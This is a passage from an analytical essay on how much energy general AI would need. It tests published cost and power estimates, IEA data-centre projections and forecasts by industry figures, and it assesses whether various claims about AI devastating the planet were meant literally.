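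Eight billion is also an arbitrary number. Machines don't sleep, so fewer of them could do the same work. Suppose a billion people each do mainly intellectual work for 2,000 hours a year. About 230 million copies running day and night would cover those hours and draw 0.23 TW at 1 kW each, or 7% of the world's electricity. At 100 kW each they would draw 23 TW, more than all the energy the world uses now. But if copies were cheap and useful enough, companies might want far more than eight billion.

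### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders on cost

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives the best-known argument that general AI would cost too much to run. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest, which defined general AI roughly as AI that anyone can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They took those tasks to include physical work by robots.

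Their estimate of the electricity goes as follows:

1. The brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, and a general AI might need about as much.
2. An NVIDIA H100 chip does about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, so the upper figure takes a million chips.
3. Each chip draws 700 watts at most. Doubling that for other equipment, doubling again for cooling and halving for average load gives 1.4 kW.
4. At $0.07 per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 10 cents an hour per chip, or $100,000 an hour for the million.

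Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare this with the roughly $10 an hour at which a machine would undercut well-paid office workers. The electricity alone would cost 10,000 times that much. At their assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the whole machine would cost $2.5 million an hour, and electricity would make up only 4% of that.

The paper also considers whether very cheap fusion power could make such a machine practical. A hundred million copies at 1 GW each would release 10¹⁷ watts, or 100,000 TW. The paper notes that this is comparable to all the sunlight reaching the Earth and would make the planet uninhabitable. A simple heat balance gives an average surface temperature of about 61 °C. The argument is correct for a hundred million extremely inefficient machines, but a single one would use as much power as a large data centre does now.

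Allyn-Feuer and Sanders do not think that energy rules out general AI. They call it possible and likely, and they invested their careers in it. They gave a 16% chance that its running cost would fall below $25 an hour by 2043 if earlier steps, such as finding the right algorithms, had succeeded. They gave a 0.4% chance that all ten of their conditions would hold by then.

### Testing the assumptions

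The estimate of 1.4 kW per chip is about right. Its allowance for cooling is too high and its average load is too low, but the two errors almost cancel. The method Epoch AI used for Grok 4 gives 1.26 kW for the same chip.

The brain estimate is much weaker. It starts from the common figures of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and adds five orders of magnitude. Three come from a study by Beniaguev and colleagues, who needed a network of about 1,000 artificial neurons to reproduce the behaviour of one real neuron. The other two come from the observation that a neuron computes even when it doesn't fire. It fires about once a second but could fire about 100 times a second, and each of those opportunities requires computing whether to fire.

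The second correction seems to be applied to the wrong count. The starting figure is for signals at each of 10¹⁵ synapses, but whether a neuron fires is determined once for the whole cell. If this happens 100 times a second in each of 10¹¹ neurons and takes 1,000 FLOP each time, the total is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Computation in a neuron's branches between signals could raise this figure, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had already allowed for most of that complexity with their factor of 1,000.

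They were also unsure how much of the brain's computation an AI would need. A call-centre worker's brain runs a visual system, a sense of smell and athletic reflexes during every call, but a machine doing the same job could leave these out. They therefore spread their probability evenly over ten possibilities, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less to 10²⁵ or more. That gives only a 10% chance that 10¹⁶ is enough, while Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is. This difference accounts for most of the disagreement about cost.

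Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were nearly certain that if general AI cost no more than a human by 2043, the reason would be that it needed far less computation than a brain. They expected chips to supply only one or two of the five orders of magnitude required. That prediction has held up so far. The next table compares their 2023 figures with those for NVIDIA's Rubin chip, using Ibarra and colleagues' full cost of $3.57 an hour and assuming 8-bit numbers and 20% utilisation.

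| FLOP/s needed | Full cost per hour, H100 (2023) | Full cost per hour, Rubin (2026) | Electricity per hour, Rubin, at $0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | $2.50 | $1 | 5 cents |
| 10¹⁷ | $250 | $100 | $5 |
| 10²¹ | $2.5 million | $1 million | $50,000 |

The comparison puts Rubin at a disadvantage, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders in effect assumed that an H100 would run at about half its full 8-bit speed. If Rubin did the same, its costs would fall by another factor of 2.5. Even so, no plausible improvement in chips will soon make a machine that needs 10²¹ FLOP/s compete with an office worker on cost, although one that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would already be cheaper than almost any worker.

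A company can run seven Rubin chips for $25 an hour, and at 20% utilisation they together perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The break-even point for cost and the danger point for heat therefore both lie within the range Carlsmith finds plausible.

### What AI work costs in 2026

Barak estimated in 2022 that a model with ten trillion parameters would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour to imitate a person, and doubted that a system costing $1,000 an hour would replace workers on a large scale. Tokens are now far cheaper. In an example from Oviedo and colleagues, a server with eight H100 chips, at $2.50 an hour each, produces about 8 million tokens an hour for $20, or $2.40 per million. At that price, the tokens in Barak's estimate would cost between 24 cents and $2.40 an hour. Most of the drop comes from doing more with smaller models, so the two estimates are for models of different sizes.

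Luo and colleagues' coding agent used an average of 830 Wh per task. On two chips drawing a combined 1.4 kW, that implies about 36 minutes of work. If each chip cost $3.57 an hour, the task would cost about $4.20, including 6 cents for electricity. A worker paid $25 an hour earns $4.20 in about ten minutes. A commercial service could cost more or less.

These prices also limit how much harm AI computing could do through heat. If the world spent all of its yearly output of $209 trillion on running Rubin chips, it could run about 6.7 billion of them, drawing 17 TW, which is less than the world's present energy use. Chips would have to draw 210 TW from fuel-burning or nuclear plants to release 1 watt of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. Even if the chips were free, that electricity would cost 44% of world output at $50 per megawatt-hour. Computing could seriously heat the planet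 only if the economy were much larger or power were much cheaper.

### Comparing a person with a machine

Comparing the energy a person and an AI use on the same task can favour either one, depending on what counts as the person's energy. The table compares the coding agent's 830 Wh with one hour of a programmer's work, assuming the task would take a programmer an hour.

| What counts as the person's energy | Energy for one hour of work | Agent's use as a multiple |
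|---|---|---|
| The brain | 12 Wh | 70 |
| The whole body | 100 Wh | 8 |
| An average share of world energy use | 2,400 Wh | 0.35 |
| A year's share divided by 2,000 working hours | 10,500 Wh | 0.08 |

The last two rows make the agent look slightly too efficient, because they include the fuel used to generate the person's electricity but not the agent's. An average thermal power station uses about 2,000 Wh of fuel to generate 830 Wh. Counting that fuel almost removes the agent's advantage over a person's average share of world energy use.

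A stronger objection to counting all the energy a person uses is that a programmer who loses a task to an AI still eats, heats a home and takes holidays. The agent's electricity adds to that use, and only the energy that the work itself required can be saved. A laptop uses perhaps 50 Wh in an hour, much less than the agent. But if the programmer commutes by car, a daily round trip of 20 kilometres uses petrol equivalent to about 1,600 Wh for each hour of an eight-hour day. An AI could therefore save energy by making the commute unnecessary, as long as the programmer doesn't drive somewhere else instead.

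The useful number for predicting energy demand is the extra electricity AI uses minus whatever it displaces. The brain is the right comparison for judging whether intelligence needs a lot of energy.

### Projections to 2030

In April 2026 the IEA projected that electricity use by data centres of all kinds would rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of the world's electricity. By November it had raised the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, with AI-focused sites responsible for about three quarters of the growth in data centres' electricity use, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Using 1,000 TWh in a year would mean an average of 114 GW, about 0.6% of all the energy the world uses now.

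Data centres' capacity is larger than their average power use because they rarely run at full load. According to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the same outlook, the world's data centres have a capacity of 120 GW but used an average of 55 GW in 2025, and the IEA expects another 120 GW of capacity by the end of the decade.

If AI-focused data centres triple their electricity use by 2030, as the IEA projects, they will draw about 53 GW on average. That could run 53 million copies of a general AI needing 1 kW each, 530,000 copies needing 100 kW, or 53 copies needing 1 GW. So there will almost certainly be enough electricity for a first general AI, even if the high estimates are right. Billions of copies could run by 2030 only if each needed no more than about 10 watts.

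Carbon emissions would be noticeable but limited. TRT Haber reports that the IEA expects gas to supply about 60% of the electricity for American data centres by 2030, and coal to supply about half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. The IEA also expects emissions linked to data centres worldwide to rise 70% by then. In its April report, it expected them to reach about 350 million tonnes of CO₂ in 2035, equal to 0.9% of present energy-related emissions.

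### Aschenbrenner's 100 GW cluster

Some people in the industry expect much faster growth. The best-known forecast is in *Situational Awareness*, an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who founded an investment firm focused on general AI. According to a summary in the science magazine Nautilus, he expects the most advanced models to run on 10 GW by 2028, at a cost of several hundred billion dollars, and on 100 GW by 2030, at a cost of a trillion dollars. He proposed powering them with natural gas and called the 100 GW cluster "surprisingly doable" because it would need only about 1,200 new wells.

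A 100 GW cluster would be a huge industrial project, using 3% of the world's electricity and twice as much power as the 93 large AI sites tracked by the IEA. Asianet Newsable puts those sites' combined capacity at about 50 GW once they are complete. But the cluster's heat would have a negligible effect on the planet, at 0.0002 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Supplying the cluster with gas would raise global energy-related CO₂ emissions by about 1%.

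The critique in Nautilus is therefore about speed. It accepts that AI will soon outsmart people and that general AI could greatly speed up science. It argues that making much more of an advanced product requires making more of every component, and that anything requiring people to approve plans and move materials is slow. For example, the particle physics laboratory CERN spent $20 million and several years just planning its next collider. The critique concludes that only someone out of touch with the real world could expect a 100 GW cluster and a robot workforce within six years.

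The recent pace of construction falls between the two views. If the power of the largest AI site keeps doubling every ten months, it will grow from about 1 GW in November 2026 to 6 GW at the end of 2028 and 31 GW at the end of 2030. It would reach 100 GW in 2032, roughly two years late. But a 31 GW site would use more than half of the power the IEA expects all AI-focused data centres to draw in 2030, so either the trend will slow or the IEA's projection is too low.

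### Grid connections, turbines, permits and chips

Fatih Birol, who heads the IEA, expects the world to add about 12,000 GW of generating capacity over the next decade, compared with 5,000 GW in the last, according to Infobae's *La capacidad eléctrica mundial crecerá más del doble en la próxima década* (2026). Much of this will be solar and wind power, which produces well below its maximum most of the time. If the new plants average 30% of capacity, they will supply about 3.6 TW. That would power less than half of eight billion one-kilowatt machines, even if none of it went to cars, factories or air conditioning.

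Connecting new sites to a grid takes time. Infobae reports that more than 2,500 GW of projects, including power plants, storage and large consumers, are waiting for connections. The IEA estimates that yearly investment in grids has to rise by about half from its present $400 billion to meet demand in 2030. Asianet Newsable reports that planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would need far more power than the local grids can support at peak times. The IEA expects that some of these data centres will never be built.

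Developers can try to avoid the wait by generating their own power, but equipment then becomes the bottleneck. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant has to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, because its demand swings and its turbines sometimes need repair. At that rate, Aschenbrenner's cluster would need 130 to 170 GW of turbines. TRT Haber puts the gas plants planned in connection with American data centres at about 180 GW, nearly as much gas capacity as the whole European Union has. But the IEA expects only 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power to be serving data centres by 2030, and satellite images show that developers have started work on about a fifth of the on-site projects in the United States.

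AI chips are scarce too, and the IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory they use to last at least until the end of 2027. Companies also have to borrow more, because construction now costs more than they can cover with their own money. Local opposition to data centres is growing.

These limits support the view that energy will slow AI down, but they are weak evidence that it will stop AI, because most of them come from how long it takes to build factories, power lines and power plants. The IEA expects that investment in removing the bottlenecks could lead to faster growth after 2030.

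### Why cheaper computation can raise total use

More efficient chips don't necessarily reduce the electricity AI uses, because of what economists call a rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described this effect in 1865, when better steam engines had made coal power cheaper and Britain burned more coal as a result.

Whether total use rises depends on how strongly people respond to the lower price. Let ε be the percentage by which use increases when the price falls by 1%. If the price of a task falls in proportion to its energy use, then

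new energy use = old energy use × (efficiency gain)^(ε − 1)

With a tenfold gain in efficiency, energy use falls by about two thirds if ε is 0.5, stays the same if ε is 1 and doubles if ε is 1.3. In practice, electricity is only a few percent of the cost of computing, so cheaper chips affect the price more than energy savings do. Better software usually reduces both chip and energy costs.

AI has so far shown a strong rebound. Taken literally, the IEA's figures mean that AI-focused data centres did at least 15 times as much work in 2025 as the year before, because they used 50% more electricity and did ten times as much work with each unit of it. The major model providers reported only three times as many active users, so the average user must also have been using AI much more heavily. Lower prices don't explain all of this growth, because the models also became more useful.

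Human attention limits how much power some uses of AI can take. If eight billion people each asked a chatbot 100 short questions a day, the answers would take only about 10 GW. Agents work without anyone watching, so attention limits them much less. If everyone gave an agent 24 tasks a day at 100 Wh each, as in Ritchie's example, the total would be 0.8 TW, about a quarter of the world's electricity. Efficiency gains make it possible to run a general AI on little power, but the total used by all AI systems may still be large.

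### Energy used because of AI

AI can also change how much energy the rest of the economy uses. *The Rise of AI*, from the American think tank the National Center for Energy Analytics, estimates that an extra $10 trillion of wealth would increase energy use by the equivalent of five billion barrels of oil over a decade, or about 3 EJ a year. By these figures, the increase is about the same size as the 950 TWh (3.4 EJ) of electricity that the IEA, in its April report, expects data centres to use in 2030, though the think tank argues that it will far exceed the energy needed to run AI.

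The IEA gives better support for the think tank's conclusion. It estimates that economic growth caused by AI could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, or 6 to 24 EJ at the present level of demand. It expects much of the growth to be in services and rich countries, where extra income adds relatively little to energy use. Existing uses of AI, such as running factories and power grids more efficiently, could also save more than 13 EJ a year by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. AI could therefore raise or lower energy demand overall, and the IEA thinks that energy policy and technology will matter much more.

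### Rapid industrial growth

General AI could have a much larger effect if it also controlled robots that did physical work. Factories could then build more factories and robots without being limited by the number of human workers. Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at Coefficient Giving, has tried to calculate how fast such an economy could grow. He uses input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other, to estimate how quickly the whole system could reproduce itself if labour were free. His main result, in Forethought's *how fast is post agi growth*, is that the economy would double roughly once a year, even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation.

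The next table shows how long energy use would take to grow from the present 19 TW to several physical limits if it grew in step with the economy. It compares annual doubling with growth of 2% a year.

| Limit | Power (TW) | Years at 2% growth | Years if energy use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat of 1 watt per square metre | 510 | 166 | 4.7 |
| Solar farms on all land | 1,490 | 220 | 6.3 |
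| Waste heat that warms the Earth by 7 °C | 12,000 | 326 | 9.3 |
| All sunlight the Earth absorbs | 122,000 | 443 | 12.6 |

With annual doubling, limits that now seem centuries away would arrive within about a decade of full automation. The first serious limit would be land for solar power, heat for nuclear power, and carbon emissions for fossil fuels. The carbon limit would arrive within a year or two.

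Energy supply could slow such growth. Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. An economy that ran only on those panels could not double much faster than once a year, even if it used all its electricity to make more of them. Binder argues that a fast-growing economy would use cheap, disposable equipment instead, since it would replace everything within a few years anyway. He also argues that scarce raw materials would not be an absolute limit.

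A calculation of how fast an economy could grow is not a forecast, because it leaves out whether anyone would want so many goods and whether people living near the new factories would allow them. Binder thinks competition would make it hard for any country to limit its growth. But countries already protect land from development at some economic cost, and the harm from waste heat would become obvious long before it was irreversible. It is also uncertain when enough robots would be available. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 60% chance that cheap, capable robots would exist in large numbers by 2043 if cheap general AI existed by then, and Nautilus expects the robot revolution to take decades at best.

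In this scenario, very little of the heat would come from computing. A hundred million copies of a general AI at 1 kW each would draw 0.1 TW, less than the IEA expects data centres to draw in 2030. If these copies directed an industrial economy that used 510 TW, they would account for 0.02% of its energy use, and the rest would go to mines, furnaces, factories and transport. People could do the same damage without general AI by expanding industry to the same size, though much more slowly. The damage would depend on how much industry people allowed, where they put it and how they powered it, and they would make most of these decisions after the first general AI existed.

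## Which statements were meant literally

No scientist is known to have published the claim in its strongest wording, that building one general AI with current technology would devastate the planet's surface. Nor is any author known to have later taken it back or called it an exaggeration. Someone may have said it in a talk or interview, since these are hard to trace, but attributing it to a particular person would require a source.

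The wording also differs from the documented claims. Saying that a machine would devastate the planet implies that somebody could build it. Stiefel and Coggan and the Radboud group argue that nobody will build one, because the energy or other resources aren't there. The people who have talked about covering the Earth with computers expect general AI to succeed. Someone may have mixed these two kinds of statement, but this is a guess.

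To judge whether a documented statement was meant literally, it helps to check whether it includes a number, whether that number follows from assumptions the speaker has stated, and whether the speaker stands by the statement when someone reads it literally.

### From a "hard limit" to "challenges"

Stiefel and Coggan made their claim first in a preprint and then in a journal. The preprint is dated May 2020, which can't be right for this text because it discusses ChatGPT and cites web pages retrieved in May 2023. They probably finished it shortly before the journal received their paper on 15 June 2023.

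| | Preprint | Published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "A Hard Energy Use Limit" | "The energy challenges" |
| What energy use does | "will prevent" the system | "significant if not insurmountable barrier" |
| Which system | Superintelligence | Any general AI, and superintelligence above all |
| Using microchips for it | "doomed to fail" | "likely doomed to fail" |
| Lowest estimate | 10 TW | 970 TW |
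| Highest estimate | 7.8 × 10¹⁰ TW | 7.8 × 10¹² TW |

The published version is worded more cautiously than the preprint, but its high and low estimates are both about a hundred times larger. For the high estimate, counting everybody alive added more than correcting the slowdown took away. That correction alone should have reduced the low estimate from 10 TW to about 1 TW. The low estimate rose because the published version left out the thousandfold saving for emulation, which the preprint had included in its lowest case.

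Stiefel and Coggan don't explain these changes. Reviewers may have asked for softer wording, as they often do. The journal published the paper as a "Perspective", a category for articles that usually present a viewpoint rather than new measurements.

They clearly mean the argument literally. In both versions they write that superintelligence is impossible with present-day semiconductors, though not in principle, and they suggest building machines from organic molecules instead. They compare their formula to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and invite readers to try other values. But they insist that any reasonable values would give far more power than a large industrial country uses. That claim is much too strong, since even the top of Carlsmith's main range is only 100 kW.

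Extending the claim to general AI also needed a calculation they didn't do. Without the factor of three for surpassing people, their published figures give 320 TW for one human-level machine, compared with the corrected 78 TW. They use the enormous figures as a reason to think nobody will build such a machine, and never say that it would damage the Earth's surface.

### "Boil the ocean"

In business, "boil the ocean" is an idiom for taking on an impossibly large task or making a job far bigger than it needs to be. A manager who tells an analyst not to boil the ocean wants a narrower study.

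The idiom "boil the ocean" is easy to misunderstand when the subject is AI, because computers do turn electricity into heat. An engineer who complains that a plan to train one model on every human skill would boil the ocean means that the plan is too ambitious. Someone who doesn't know the idiom could repeat the complaint as a prediction about the sea, and the next person might add that scientists have calculated it.

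A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 117 billion years to boil the oceans dry, more than eight times the age of the universe. Rerunning evolution on today's chips would take enough energy to do it, but nobody plans to run that computation. Anyone who means "boil the oceans" literally should be able to say which computation would do it and how many operations it takes. There is no evidence that the claim about devastating the planet began as this idiom, though it could have started with a similar mistake.

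### An Earth covered in data centres

The remark closest to the strongest wording comes from someone who expected general AI to work. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought it fairly likely that the whole surface of the Earth would soon be "covered with data centers and power stations". Cade Metz printed the remark in *Genius Makers*, his 2021 book about AI researchers. Stairs, the founding editor of the Design-Altruism-Project website, quotes it along with Sutskever's reasoning that a data centre running many AIs much smarter than people would be so valuable that the first thing its owners would ask for is another one.

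Sutskever was predicting what the success of general AI would lead to. His prediction assumes that the first data centre already runs general AI, so it can't support the view that energy rules it out. He seems to have meant it as a real forecast, since he said how likely he thought it was, but he gave no figure for power.

The forecast implies enough computing to run roughly 5 trillion general AIs at 1 kW per copy, more than 600 for every person alive. If data centres draw one gigawatt per square kilometre and solar farms supply 10 watts per square metre, each square kilometre of data centre needs about 100 square kilometres of solar farms. Dividing the Earth's whole surface in that proportion, oceans included, would leave almost all of it under solar panels and about 5 million square kilometres for data centres, which would draw 5,000 TW. This would certainly devastate the surface, but the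 damage would come from trillions of machines rather than one.

Sutskever expected the first general AI to be much smaller, and has described it as a very large data centre that uses as much energy as 10 million homes. If these are average American homes, that is about 12 GW, or 0.4% of the world's electricity.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar but more tentative remark on Theo Von's podcast, after visiting a data centre of about one gigawatt under construction in Texas. He guessed that "a lot of the world gets covered in data centers over time", then said he didn't know. The Daily Grail, a blog critical of him, presents this as his vision of an Earth tiled with data centres. It also reports that he suggested people might need a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that collects its energy. Altman gave no number, and it would be unfair to treat his guess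 as a calculation.

Elon Musk has said more firmly that the Earth is too small. According to Fortune (2026), he argued in February 2026 that AI "can't scale very much on earth" and that orbit would be the cheapest place for it within 30 to 36 months. He was thinking of using some percentage of the Sun's power. Even a millionth of the Sun's output is about 380 million TW, roughly 3,000 times the sunlight the Earth absorbs, so he is right that the Earth is too small for AI on that scale. But the IEA expects data centres of all kinds to use only 114 GW in 2030, which is tiny by comparison. Musk's company SpaceX would profit from launching the equipment. It should be clear by early 2029 whether his cost forecast was correct.

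### Altman's energy breakthrough

Altman's best-known remark about energy sounds more like a claim of impossibility. At a Bloomberg event in Davos on 16 January 2024, he said "there's no way to get there without a breakthrough" (Reuters, *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough*, 2024).

He was talking about the power supply for future AI, which he expected to use vastly more energy than people thought. Fortune (2024) quotes him as asking for nuclear fusion, much cheaper solar power with storage, "or something at massive scale". Cheaper solar power would be a breakthrough in price, so even on a literal reading he was mostly saying that AI would be too expensive to power with the energy sources of 2024, not that it couldn't exist or that it would ruin the planet.

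Altman gave no number and didn't define "there", so the remark is almost impossible to test. AI models have improved a great deal since January 2024 without any electricity from fusion, but he could answer that they haven't got there yet. He evidently took the matter seriously, since Reuters also reports that he put $375 million of his own money into a fusion company in 2021. That gives him a financial interest in the claim, although he may have invested because he already believed it.

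Others have since read the remark more broadly. TechRadar called it "a blunt reality check on the path to superintelligent AI" and introduced it with doubts about whether language models can ever rival human intelligence. Altman was talking about electricity, and those doubts would remain even if electricity were free.

Stiefel and Coggan similarly support their energy argument by quoting his comment that ChatGPT's computing costs were "eye-watering". The article they cite is about a paid version of ChatGPT, so he was presumably talking about money. Electricity is such a small part of the cost that a large computing bill is weak evidence of an energy limit.

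By June 2025 Altman was talking about AI needing a "significant fraction" of the Earth's power, according to the blog post *Sam Altman*. If that meant a tenth of the world's electricity, AI would draw 0.33 TW, about 18 times as much as AI-focused data centres averaged in 2025. Supplying that much power would be a huge industrial undertaking, but the amount would be less than 2% of all the energy the world uses.

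### The 1999 forecast

People have greatly overestimated computing's need for electricity before. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, and that the country therefore had to build many more coal-fired power stations. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the physicist Lovins (2025) recounts the episode as a warning about AI.

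That forecast at least had a number and a date, so anyone could check it. Data centres used about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024, four years after the deadline. That figure leaves out personal computers, phones and networks, which also count as information technology. But even if the full share were three times as large, the forecast would have been nearly four times too high.

Improved efficiency is probably the main reason. At Koomey's historical rate, the energy per operation would have fallen about 10,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, so computing could have grown 10,000-fold without using more electricity. The real improvement may have been slower, but any forecast that largely ignored it was bound to be too high.

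Many people, including senior officials, believed the forecast. Lovins says that companies built hundreds of power plants nobody needed, and that their investors lost money. Deregulation of electricity markets also encouraged companies to build at the time, so the forecast was probably only partly responsible.

According to Fortune, Ami Badani, the marketing chief of the chip designer Arm, said in 2024 that AI could use a quarter of all American power by the end of the decade. The United States uses roughly 4,200 TWh of electricity a year, so a quarter would be about 1,050 TWh, slightly more than the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use for all purposes in 2030.

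A forecast can also be too high without anyone exaggerating. By February 2025, customers had asked the Texas grid operator for 99 GW of new connections, including 41 GW for data centres, on a grid whose record peak was 85.5 GW. Lovins expects developers will never build many of the data centres they have proposed. A forecast that counts all such requests as future demand will be much too high.

The 1999 forecast is a good reason to check whether a projection allows for efficiency, but it doesn't prove today's projections wrong. Lovins, who has campaigned for energy efficiency for decades, wrote in May 2025 that AI's effect on American electricity demand was still hard to distinguish from normal variation. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres worldwide rose by 50% that year. Even a correct forecast of demand would show only how much people want to use AI, not how much energy a single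 general AI needs.

### What exaggeration is worth

Vivid claims can draw attention to real problems. Altman was right in 2024 that many people underestimated how much electricity AI would use, and few of them would have noticed revised figures for electricity use. Stiefel and Coggan give a memorable reason to study how the brain does so much on 12 watts. Sutskever's forecast raises the question of whether anyone would stop building data centres once each one could pay for the next, which can't be answered from the energy needs of one machine.

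When a vivid claim turns out to be false, people may also dismiss smaller claims that are true. Someone who learns that no data centre will boil the sea may pay less attention to the gas turbines in Memphis, for which the evidence of harm is much stronger.

Exaggerated forecasts of demand can also cost people money. Lovins warns that the United States could spend hundreds of billions of dollars on power plants and grids for data centres that never open, with other customers paying part of the bill. He cites a Virginia state study that found AI-related demand could add $14 to $37 a month to household electricity bills by 2040, before inflation. Alarming predictions about energy often come from people who sell it or invest in it, as they did from the coal industry in 1999. That interest is a good reason to ask for the calculations, though it doesn't make the predictions wrong.

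The most serious harm may be false reassurance. A government that accepted Stiefel and Coggan's argument against a takeover by superintelligent machines might decide not to prepare for one. If their estimate of a single machine's energy use is a billion times too high, as Carlsmith's work suggests it may be, that decision would rest on a mistaken comparison of brains and computers.

The verdicts below apply the three questions to each statement.

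| Statement | Number | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Building one general AI would devastate the planet's surface (no known author) | None | Nobody to ask what it meant; false if Carlsmith's range is right, true of rerunning evolution on today's chips within a lifetime |
| Krauss: a computer matching one mind needs more than 10 TW | 10 TW | Meant literally, as an estimate for computers of the time; he didn't state how much computation he assumed |
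| Stiefel and Coggan, preprint: energy use "will prevent" superintelligence | 10 to 7.8 × 10¹⁰ TW | Meant literally; stated assumptions, but errors in the arithmetic |
| Stiefel and Coggan, published: a barrier to any general AI | 970 to 7.8 × 10¹² TW | Meant literally; the figures are for superintelligence and assume brain-like computation |
| Guest: "we'd run out of natural resources" | None | Apparently meant literally; the theorem gives no energy figure |
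| AI would "boil the ocean" | 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, if physical | Usually an idiom for an impossibly large task |
| Sutskever: data centres and power stations will cover the Earth | None given; about 5,000 TW if literal | A serious forecast of what success would bring, so no evidence of impossibility |
| Altman, 2024: AI needs an energy breakthrough | None | Meant seriously, about the supply and price of power |
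| Altman, podcast: data centres will cover much of the world | None | A guess, which he immediately qualified |
| Musk: AI can't scale very much on Earth | Orbit cheapest within 30 to 36 months | A forecast about cost; true of Earth only at enormous scale |
| US coal industry, 1999: half of US electricity for information technology by 2020 | 50% | Meant literally, and wrong by a wide margin |
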